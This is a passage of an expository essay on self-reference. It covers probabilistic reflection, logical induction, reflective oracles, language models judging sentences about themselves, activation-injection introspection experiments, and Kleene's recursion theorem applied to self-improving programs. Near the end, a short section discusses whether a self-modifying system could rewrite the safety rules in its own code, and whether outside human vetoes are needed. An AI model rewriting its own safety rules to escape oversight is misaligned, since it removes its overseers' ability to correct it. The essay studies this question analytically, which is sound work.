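The Logic of Proofs cannot produce a contradiction. Gass and Studer state that replacing every reason in any of its theorems with a plain "it is known that" gives a theorem of S4. A contradiction in the Logic of Proofs would therefore become a contradiction in S4, which is consistent. However, this logic has the same limitation as the operators, because t:A contains the sentence A itself rather than a name for it. Its reasons can refer to themselves, but an agent using it cannot form the sentence "I have no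 reason to believe this sentence".

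## "I give this sentence a probability below one half"

The agents in the previous section either believe a sentence or do not. A reasoner can instead give each sentence a probability from 0 to 1. The problem remains, because a sentence can refer to its own probability.

Let Pr(A) be the probability that the reasoner gives to A, and suppose that its language has a symbol for this function. The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence Q for which the reasoner's theory proves

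Q ↔ Pr(⌜Q⌝) < ½.

### Why no exactly known value works

Two assumptions lead to a contradiction:

- **Coherence.** The reasoner gives every theorem probability 1. If its theory proves that A and B are not both true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that provably equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- **Exact self-knowledge.** If A has probability x, the reasoner is certain that A has probability x.

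Suppose first that Pr(Q) is below one half. The reasoner is certain of this, and Q is equivalent to "Pr(Q) is below one half", so Pr(Q) is 1. Now suppose that Pr(Q) is one half or more. The reasoner is certain of that too, so it is certain that Q is false, and Pr(Q) is 0. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so a reasoner that is certain of its own probabilities cannot consistently give Q any probability.

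Even a small part of exact self-knowledge can lead to paradox. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) starts with a minimal system and adds only the principle that if A has probability 1, then it is certain that A has probability 1. Let M be the sentence "M does not have probability 1".

1. The system proves that if M has probability 1, then M is false. Whatever it proves has probability 1, so this conditional does.
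2. Suppose that M has probability 1. By the added principle, "M has probability 1" also has probability 1. By step 1, so does the negation of M.
3. M and its negation cannot both have probability 1, so M does not have probability 1.
4. That is what M states, so the system has proved M, and M has probability 1 after all.

This is close to Thomason's argument about belief, with certainty in place of belief.

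One response is to combine probability with Kripke's theory of truth. In *How to express self-referential probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) argues that we should state introspection with a truth predicate: if it is true that A has at least a certain probability, then the reasoner is certain that it does. The principle then need not apply to Q, because a statement about Q's probability can lack a truth value, as the liar sentence does.

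### Knowing a probability to within an interval

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a different solution in a draft called *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Their result came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes it as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. *Definability of Truth* objects that theories like Kripke's don't limit how many sentences lack a truth value and have no predicate that identifies those sentences. In the system it proposes, every sentence has a probability, and the reasoner can refer to that probability.

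The repair keeps coherence and weakens self-knowledge to a reflection principle for probabilities. For every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr(a < Pr(⌜A⌝) < b) = 1.

The reasoner is thus certain that Pr(A) lies in each open interval that contains it, however narrow, but need not be certain of the exact value. A partial converse is that if the reasoner gives any positive probability to "Pr(A) is at least a and at most b", the statement is true. If Pr(A) were above b, for instance, the reasoner would be certain of that and would give the statement probability 0.

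Pr(Q) cannot be below one half, because the reasoner would then be certain of this and Q would have probability 1. It cannot be above one half either, because Q would then have probability 0. But if Pr(Q) is exactly one half, the reasoner is certain only that it lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on. None of these intervals settles whether Pr(Q) is below one half, so the reasoner can consistently give Q a probability of one half.

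Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* uses the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The reasoner answers that the probability it assigns is almost exactly 30%, with about a 30% chance of being a tiny bit lower and a 70% chance of being a tiny bit higher.

The drawback is that Pr(Q) is actually one half, so Q is false, and the reasoner can never find this out. The sentence M from the previous argument is worse, because it makes the reasoner certain of something false. If Pr(M) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain that it was. That is what M states, so Pr(M) would be 1, which is a contradiction. Pr(M) is therefore 1, and the reasoner is certain that Pr(M) is below 1, though its error is smaller than any positive fraction. In the discussion below the post, one defender accepted such limits as modest and compared them to a programmer's habit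 of never testing whether two rounded decimals are exactly equal.

### Why such probabilities exist

The argument for Q shows only that one half is not ruled out. We also need a single assignment of probabilities that works for all sentences at once. The table below shows the idea for Q alone. Its last two columns give the probability Q must have, given what the reasoner knows about Q's actual probability.

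| Actual probability of Q | Required, with exact self-knowledge | Required, with open intervals |
|---|---|---|
| below one half | 1 | 1 |
| one half | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| above one half | 0 | 0 |

A satisfactory value is one that meets its own requirement. The middle column has none. In the last column, one half does.

For all sentences together, take any coherent assignment and list every true statement of the form "a < Pr(⌜A⌝) < b" about it. Say that a second assignment fits the first if it is coherent and certain of everything on the list. We want an assignment that fits itself. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees one if three conditions hold:

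- Every assignment has at least one that fits it. This holds because the original theory has no axioms about the new symbol Pr, so we can interpret the symbol as the assignment we started with.
- A mixture of two assignments that fit also fits. This holds because both are certain of the whole list.
- Fitting survives limits. If a series of assignments approaches a limit, and the assignments that fit them approach a limit too, then the second limit fits the first.

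Open intervals matter for the third condition. If a sequence of values converges to a limit inside an open interval, the values eventually stay inside it too. Exact values lack this property. In the middle column, Q must have probability 1 at 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499, but probability 0 at their limit, 0.5.

### Objections to the first repair

One reader of the draft objected that its main theorem was trivial, since an assignment using only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy it. According to the reply, the theorem's statement mistakenly limited the reflection principle to sentences without the symbol Pr. The proof covered all sentences, and Q rules out such an assignment. Another reader asked whether declaring the reasoner certain of every interval would satisfy the principle. That would violate coherence, because "Pr(A) is below 0.3" and "Pr(A) is above 0.3" cannot both be certain.

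The reader who raised the first objection also complained that nothing in the language defines the probabilities. On a related point, the post concedes that the proof shows suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that, for a theory containing PA, no program can compute a coherent assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic, even if it only has to approximate each value as closely as we ask. If a program could, we could go through the sentences one at a time and accept either the sentence or its negation, choosing one that has positive probability together with everything accepted so far. At least one of the two always does, and the program would eventually confirm it. The result would be a computable list of axioms that extends PA consistently and settles every sentence, which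 is impossible by a strengthened form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

The best available method is a program that makes a series of guesses at each sentence's probability. The guesses approach the right value, but the program never indicates how close they are. Mercier and colleagues think this is useless to a finite reasoner, for whom "a miss here is as good as a mile". They contrast it with large-sample statistics, which also relies on limits but includes information about how fast the estimates improve.

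### Prices, days and traders

Coherence is also too demanding because it requires certainty about every theorem. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then that is a theorem, and a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1+1=2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable reasoner that can be uncertain about such facts until it has had time to work them out. It becomes coherent only in the limit.

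They describe its probabilities as prices in a market.

- **Prices.** On day n the market gives each sentence a price between 0 and 1 dollar. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
- **Theorems.** A slow process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might have published everything that PA can prove in at most n characters.
- **Traders.** A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at each day's prices. A program must be able to work out the strategy for day n in a time that is at most polynomial in n.

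A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its cash and shares grows without limit, while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A value is possible if the published theorems don't yet rule it out. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

This condition forces prices to follow patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a simple program lists one theorem for each day, and the market keeps pricing that day's theorem at 70 cents. A trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and repeat. To prevent this, the price of the day's theorem must approach $1, even if its proof won't appear for centuries.

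The traders' orders must also change continuously with the prices. Without this restriction, Q would make a logical inductor impossible, because a trader could buy Q whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, and would win at every price. With it, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as a limit on how precisely traders can see the prices. They prove that for any trader there are prices at which it makes no trades. They then combine more and more traders into one large trader as the days pass, and compute prices that it cannot exploit.

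### What a logical inductor knows about its own prices

The market is a program, so arithmetic can describe it, and there are shares in sentences about its prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes how the market prices these sentences. Suppose a simple program picks a sentence and an interval for each day. The price of "today's price for the sentence is inside the interval" is close to 1 if the sentence's price that day is inside the interval by some margin, and close to 0 if it is outside by the same margin. Both the margin and the error shrink towards zero over time.

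This resembles the interval principle, except that the reasoner has to learn it. The theorem guarantees nothing when a probability is too close to the edge of the interval.

A logical inductor also trusts its future prices, with similar limits. If it is told that a sentence's future price will be above 80 cents, it values the sentence at about 80 cents or more now. This is a graded version of the reflection principle □A → A, which a consistent PA cannot prove for every A. This trust would fail if the inductor learned the future price exactly. Let A be "The price of A on day 1,000 will be below 80 cents". An inductor that knew for certain that the price would be above 80 cents would know that A is false, so it would not value A at 80 cents. The theorem therefore assumes that the inductor has only approximate information about the later price.

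The inductor also becomes confident that PA has no proof of a contradiction up to a given length. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. PA's proofs of such statements get longer as the limit rises, but the inductor learns from the pattern without needing a proof first. The probability of "PA is consistent", with no limit on proof length, stays strictly between 0 and 1 even in the long run, because PA neither proves nor refutes it.

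### Why the price approaches one half

The paradoxical sentence must now specify a day, so let Qₙ be the sentence "The price of Qₙ on day n is below 50 cents" for each day n. By the paradox-resistance theorem, the price of Qₙ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. If 50 cents is replaced by another threshold strictly between 0 and 1 dollar, the price approaches that threshold instead.

Suppose that the price stayed too low, at 45 cents or less on infinitely many days.

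1. A trader buys a full share of the day's sentence if the price is at most 45 cents, part of a share between 45 and 49 cents, and nothing above that. Its orders are therefore continuous.
2. It buys only when the price is below 50 cents. That makes Qₙ true, so every share will pay $1.
3. PA can prove what the price was by running the market's program, so the process eventually publishes Qₙ and the trader collects its dollar.
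4. The trader never holds more than one unsettled share, so it risks less than 50 cents at a time. It gains more than 50 cents on each share, over and over, and so exploits the market.

If the price were 55 cents or more on infinitely many days, a trader could sell instead. At that price Qₙ is false, so the seller keeps all the money. We can replace 45 and 55 with numbers as close to 50 as we like, so the price must approach 50 cents.

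The price can't settle at exactly 50 cents, however. Every Qₙ would then be false, and a trader that sold shares regardless of price would collect 50 cents for each and never pay out. If the price stayed just below 50 cents, every Qₙ would be true, and a steady buyer would profit. The price must therefore keep returning to both sides of the threshold, by smaller and smaller amounts, so Qₙ is true on some days and false on others.

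Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a question from a friend with a precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. If you become confident that you will, your confidence should fall, and if you become confident that you won't, it should rise. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will measure it as above or below.

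### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes long-run behavior and gives no day by which it must appear. Changing the prices on finitely many days does not stop a market from being a logical inductor, so the criterion does not constrain the price of Q₁₀₀ on day 100. The price of Q₁₀₀ does not stay near 50 cents after day 100, because it moves towards 0 or 1 once PA has proved what the price was on that day.

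There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. The daily prices of each fixed sentence approach a limit, and these limits are coherent. If a program could calculate how many days a price takes to get within a cent of its limit, or within any smaller amount, we could compute the limits, which Mercier and colleagues have shown is impossible. They do not discuss logical induction, but their complaint about limits without rates of convergence applies to it.

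It is still an advance on guesses that merely converge. Mercier and colleagues end their paper by asking for a computable way to learn logical facts that lies between knowing every theorem and ignoring logic. A logical inductor is a candidate, since patterns affect its prices before it has the proofs. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their own algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently and has no method for deciding which questions to spend time on.

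### Answering at random

Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described in 2015, are a third way to handle Q. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability above q?", where the program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below q. At exactly q, it may answer at random, with any bias.

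The counterpart of Q is a program that queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below, the program would always output 1. The probability is therefore exactly one half, and the oracle answers yes half the time. Every value is allowed at the threshold, as in the last column of the earlier table, and Kakutani's theorem again shows that a consistent set of answers exists. No program can compute such an oracle, but Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a program can approach it in the limit.

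| | Interval reflection | Logical induction | Reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the reasoner can know about its own probability** | Every open interval that contains it | Its approximate value, with a shrinking margin | Whether it is above or below any other number |
| **Probability in the paradoxical case** | Exactly one half | Approaches one half | Exactly one half |
| **When this holds** | From the start | In the long run, with no date | From the start |
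| **Can a program compute it?** | No | Yes, each day's prices, but very slowly | Only in the limit |

The oracle's randomness is real, whereas the first two reasoners are uncertain only because of what they don't know. A logical inductor's price on a given day is a definite number, and anyone with enough time can calculate whether it is below 50 cents.

### Using these probabilities to make decisions

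An agent can satisfy the interval principle and still choose badly. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gives the example of a sentence Z, which says that its own probability is below 0.1. The agent can choose option A, which pays 10 if Z is false and nothing if Z is true, or option B, which pays 5. Z has probability 0.1, so A seems to be worth 9 on average. But suppose the agent calculates each option's expected payoff conditional on choosing it, and that it will choose B. The probability that it chooses A is then 0, but the agent is certain only that this probability is below every positive fraction, so it can treat the probability as a tiny positive number and divide by it. The interval principle does not constrain the result, so the agent may conclude that Z is more than 50% likely if it chooses A. That makes A look worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B and never discovers its mistake.

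One proposed reply is that the agent should calculate the average payoff of A directly, without assuming that it chooses A. Several agents that do this end up in a Nash equilibrium, in which none can gain by changing its own choice alone. Reflective oracles lead to the same kind of outcome, and their random answers supply any random choices the equilibrium requires. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, an outcome FairBot avoided.

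Levine suggests using logical induction for an agent that, unlike FairBot, must estimate how likely an unfamiliar program is to cooperate before any proof is available. The inductor would supply the estimate, but the agent would still need a rule for acting on it.

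## Language models that write and judge sentences about themselves

Most of the agents described so far are theoretical, but a large language model is a working system that can write sentences about its own sentences. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one and adds it to the text. The model then continues from the longer text and cannot change the earlier tokens.

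A model that has written "This sentence has nine" has fixed the number before finishing the sentence. If it then adds "words" and a full stop, the sentence is false, because it has five words. The model could still make the claim true by continuing, as in "This sentence has nine words if you count carefully", but nothing forces it to. In Diasynchronic Logic, an empty placeholder keeps the sentence unfinished until the agent has worked out the number. For a language model, the full stop is just another token, which it can produce whether or not the number is right.

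A model can avoid the mistake by planning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can draft a sentence, count its words and correct the number in a second draft. This helps only if the model notices the error. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) describes a weakness known from earlier experiments: models reliably fix an error that the prompt attributes to someone else, but fail to fix the same error in their own output.

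### I am a Strange Dataset

Thrush, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *I am a Strange Dataset*, tested whether models can complete and judge sentences that refer to themselves. Each of their 200 test items has a beginning and two possible endings with the same number of words. One ending makes the whole sentence true, and the other makes it false, although it would be true of the beginning alone.

One beginning is "The penultimate word in this sentence is". Its penultimate (second-to-last) word is "sentence", but adding any one word to the end makes "is" the penultimate word, so the correct ending is "is". As in the letter-counting sentences, adding an answer can change the fact that the sentence describes.

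In the generation task, a model passes an item if it gives the true ending a higher probability than the false one. In the verification task, it judges whether completed sentences are true or false. Guessing scores 50% on both. The table shows some verification scores for models that had seen a few solved examples. The last column measures only whether the model leaned more towards "true" for the true version than for the false one.

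| | Judging each sentence, % | Telling the two versions apart, % |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.3 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4 | 60.3 | 66.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 55.3 | 57.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 50.5 | 55.5 |

The human scores pool the judgements of up to ten people per sentence, so they are probably higher than one person's score would be. GPT-4 scored 66% on single sentences when it wrote out its reasoning first, and Claude 2 scored only 53%. The best model scored 57% on the generation task, within the margin of error of guessing. OpenAI did not release the probabilities needed to test GPT-4 on that task.

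The models struggled mainly with tasks such as counting words and finding their positions, rather than with self-reference. Thrush and colleagues removed the self-reference from 95 items by replacing "this sentence" with "the following sentence" and printing the original sentence underneath. Most models still scored close to chance. GPT-4 scored 1 to 12 points higher on every measure without self-reference, but only one of these differences was clearly larger than the margin of error.

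The scores date from January 2024, so they are weak evidence of how current models perform. No newer scores appear to have been published. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) still cites the near-chance result, and *Speaking of Language* (2026) lists how well models understand sentences like "This sentence is short" as a question for research.

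### Circular statements with one solution

A newer test, in *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026), uses sentences about truth. In one example, A says that B is true, B says that C is false, and C says that A is false and B is true. In Kripke's construction none of the three ever gets a value, because each one's value depends on another that doesn't have one yet. But exactly one of the eight combinations of "true" and "false" is consistent, the one in which A and B are true and C is false.

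Bae gave four open models 56 puzzles of this kind, each with four to six statements. The models had to decide whether a particular statement was true, false or undetermined, or whether no consistent combination existed. The last answer, "inconsistent", was always wrong. Each puzzle also came in two other versions with the same solution:

- In the grounded version, Bae replaced some references with the values they have in the solution. This broke the circle, so the models could work out the answer step by step.
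- In the constraint version, a list of conditions on bits replaced all talk of truth.

The models answered 32% of the circular puzzles correctly, compared with 72% of the grounded ones. They also wrongly answered "inconsistent" 31 percentage points more often on the circular puzzles. Difficulty alone does not explain this, because the models did worst on the constraint version, with 18% correct, yet answered "inconsistent" 36 points less often there than on the circular version.

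Bae concludes that models treat a circle of truth claims as a contradiction when they cannot resolve it step by step. This gives the right answer for the liar paradox but the wrong one for a solvable circle. A test of only real paradoxes would therefore reward a model for answering "paradox" whenever one sentence mentions the truth of another.

The effect was 57 points for Gemma-2-9B but only 12 for Qwen3-VL-8B, the most accurate of the four models, so stronger models may not show this effect. When Bae reran 256 prompts one at a time instead of in batches, 81 answers changed, but the average difference between circular and grounded puzzles remained.

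A smaller test compared grounded and ungrounded self-reference in ordinary English. Ungrounded sentences were judged "inconsistent" 23 points more often, but this evidence is weaker. Half of the ungrounded sentences claimed both "this very sentence is true" and "this very sentence is false". Such a sentence is false, but a model could easily confuse contradicting itself with having no consistent answer. For the other half, the difference was only 9 points, and it came from a single model.

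### Can a model notice a change in its own activations?

Anyone can check a claim about word count by counting, but it is harder to check a model's claim about its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Models learn from human writing, which includes many descriptions of people's thoughts, so they can describe their own thoughts convincingly whether or not the description is accurate. Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) raises this as a rival explanation for apparent introspection.

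Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, deals with this by planting something known in the activations:

1. The researcher finds a pattern of activations that goes with a particular concept, such as text in capital letters.
2. The prompt explains to the model that someone may inject "thoughts" into its activations.
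3. On some trials the researcher adds the pattern while the model is running. On control trials the researcher adds nothing.
4. The model has to answer whether it notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly connected it with capital letters. It reported the injection before writing anything about capitals. The order matters because the model could otherwise have inferred the injection from its own text. Lindsey warns that other details of the answer, such as describing the thought as "overly intense", may be embellishments suggested by the prompt.

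According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and less sophisticated models did much worse. Even a 20% success rate needs an explanation, because a model that only imitated human talk about thoughts would have no way to name the right concept.

False alarms matter as much as detections, because a model that always reported an injection would detect every real one. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated the experiment with open models. They tell the model that half of the trials are controls and ask, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" In a summary of the work, Macar reports modest detection rates and no false alarms across different versions of the prompt. Base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants,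 lack the ability. It appears later, in training that contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones. Lindsey told Transformer that the ability "emerged without training", which is compatible with this if he meant that nobody had trained the models for this task.

The ability may be narrower than "introspection" suggests. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also replicated the experiment in large open models and found that a model can detect that something unusual has happened even when it cannot reliably identify the injected concept. On this account, the report "I notice an injected thought" depends on the activations, but the model may be guessing when it reports what the thought is about.

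An injection is also an artificial disturbance, so these experiments do not show that models can report on their ordinary processing. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models without any injection. They compared each model's stated judgments of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities it gave to those sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a similar model.

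*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews this result alongside contrary evidence from Felix Binder and colleagues. Binder's team found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Both experiments compare the model with an outside observer. A true statement about oneself is weak evidence of introspection if an observer could have made it just as reliably with no more computation.

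Other studies lack a comparison of this kind. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) gave models 50 paradoxical tasks, such as finding a married bachelor without changing the definitions. Each prompt ended by asking the model to reflect on whether the puzzle caused "any internal sense of conflict or dissonance". This wording suggests what to report, and a report of dissonance alone cannot show whether anything in the activations corresponds to it.

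### Does a model recognise its own words?

A model also has to distinguish its own text from other people's to write true statements about "this sentence, which I am writing". Li, Li and colleagues (*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, 2026) tested this in 25 open models. Chat software labels each message as coming from the model, the user or the "system" (the instructions that set up the conversation). Li and colleagues placed the same text under each label and compared the results.

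In 13 of the models, the activations for a message labelled as the model's own differed clearly from those under the other two labels. Seven of these 13, and none of the other models, could also identify the message as their own. For example, Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B who had written a message. The probability that it answered "you" was 0.77 when the message was labelled as the model's own, but never above 0.07 under the other two labels.

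Li and colleagues then edited the activations. They replaced the relevant values for the model's own message with those from the same text under the user's label, and the probability of "you" fell to 0.07 or less in all seven configurations. The reverse edit made models more likely to attribute a user's message to themselves, though the size of the increase varied widely. The edited models could still correctly answer at least 93% of questions about the message's content or simple arithmetic, so the edits had not just impaired them generally.

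This is good evidence that the answer "you" depends on an internal state. But that state follows the label, even if the model didn't write the text. A model could therefore claim to have written words that someone else inserted under its label. Lindsey also studied this case and found that some models could distinguish their own output from words an experimenter had placed in their reply. They seemed to do so by recalling what they had earlier intended to write.

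### How a program can obtain its own code

Zhang and colleagues have a much more demanding idea of introspection. They ask what an AI system would need to keep improving itself without human help, and propose that it must be able to simulate its own operation. They start from Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, which does for programs roughly what the diagonal lemma does for sentences.

Let f be any mechanical procedure that turns programs into programs and always finishes. The theorem states that there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). The proof is short:

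1. For any program u, let d(u) be the program that runs u on u's own code, treats the output as a program, and runs that program on whatever input it receives.
2. Given f, write a program v that turns any u into f(d(u)).
3. Let e be d(v). By step 1, e runs v on v's own code and then runs the output. By step 2, that output is f(d(v)), which is f(e).
4. So e behaves exactly like f(e).

For example, let f(x) be the program "print the code x". The theorem then gives a program that prints its own code. Programmers call this a quine, after the philosopher. Here is one in Python, almost the same as the one Zhang and colleagues use:

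`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The quoted text is a template for the whole line. The last instruction inserts the template, with its quotation marks, into the gap marked %r, and prints the result. This is Quine's trick of appending a phrase to its own quotation.

Let f(x) be the program "simulate x for at most T steps". The theorem gives a program that simulates itself for at most T steps, which Nigel Cutland's textbook calls "introspection". Without the limit, the program would simulate itself simulating itself and never finish. Even with a limit, a program cannot get its own output early by simulating itself, since simulating a step takes at least as long as performing it. Self-simulation is more useful for testing a changed version of the program before adopting it.

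Zhang and colleagues therefore add a procedure that evaluates the simulation and another that modifies the code in response. To build a self-improving program, they apply Kleene's theorem with f(x) as the modified version of x. But this gives a program that behaves exactly like its own modified version, so the modification does not change its behaviour. A simple fix is to let f(x) be the program "print the modified version of x". The theorem then gives a program that prints an improved version of itself, provided that the modification is an improvement.

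### What is proved about self-improving programs

For Zhang and colleagues, complete introspection requires a system to model its own computation, run the model to predict its behaviour, compare the predictions with what happens, and modify itself accordingly. The model must cover everything in the system that might need to change. Some of their claims about such systems are much better supported than others.

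| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Programs that simulate themselves exist | Proof, from Kleene's theorem |
| No algorithm can decide for every program whether it performs well enough | Proof, from a theorem of Henry Rice |
| A program that can make any chosen edit to its own code, without outside help, must contain a description of itself | Proof, under these assumptions |
| A self-improving program of their kind can turn itself into any other program | A proof with a gap |
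| Only systems with complete introspection can keep improving themselves | Conjecture, beyond the formal model |
| Current language models have only "quasi-introspection" | Assessment of experiments and architectures |

The proof in the third row uses the fact that a program able to make any edit to its own code can also make an empty edit, which means writing out its whole code unchanged. A finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself plus something else, so the program must store a description of its code and expand it, as a quine does. The assumption about outside help matters because an ordinary program can read its own code from a file.

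The gap in the fourth row is that the proof has the program run through all possible texts until it reaches the desired one, while Zhang and colleagues' definition says that the rule stored in the program determines each change. A program whose rule always returns its code unchanged fits the definition but never turns into anything else. The proof works if we may choose the rule, but then it shows only that a suitable program can reach any other program, including worse ones.

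The theorem that Zhang and colleagues prove supports the claim that having a safety rule in a system's code does not guarantee the rule's survival. They argue for a stronger conclusion, that a system could rewrite any safety rule in its own code, so protection has to come from outside, for example from people who can veto changes. But a program whose modification rule changes neither itself nor the safety rule will keep both. Outside protection may still be wise, since it is hard to verify that a complicated program has this property.

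### "Quasi-introspection"

Kleene's theorem does not show whether any particular language model can simulate itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and judge current models by reviewing experiments. They find partial self-modelling, since models can often estimate whether they know an answer. They consider self-simulation weak and self-evaluation unreliable, because reflecting on a mistake sometimes reinforces it. They describe self-modification as shallow, with benefits that usually level off after a few rounds. They call this combination quasi-introspection.

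They suggest three reasons for the shortfall:

- A model has no known access to its complete set of weights, the numbers that training has fixed. The weights are also far too large to fit into the text it can process at once.
- The computation for a single token passes through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot repeat a calculation until the result stops changing. Writing out intermediate reasoning allows repetition, but only on the text, not on a model of the weights.
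- A model's statements about itself may repeat patterns from its training data.

The review also cites an earlier version of Bae's study, which reported that paradoxical prompts made a measure of the model's attention "collapse". Bae's later version, which used closely matched prompts, found a change of only about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result removes one piece of evidence for the second reason, though the limit on a single pass has separate mathematical support.

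The first reason depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A language model that can run programs could simulate its own behaviour without reading its weights, by starting a copy of itself, giving it a prompt and observing the answer. Zhang and colleagues would count the copying software as outside help unless it belonged to the system. They recognise that the boundary is a design choice, but that choice can determine whether a system meets their definition.

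Most self-description doesn't require a complete account of the system that produces it. People can't fully describe their own brains, but they can report that they have been speaking for too long. Similarly, a language model can write "This sentence has five words" without a description of its weights. It needs only to predict how the sentence will end, or to check the count before it writes the number.
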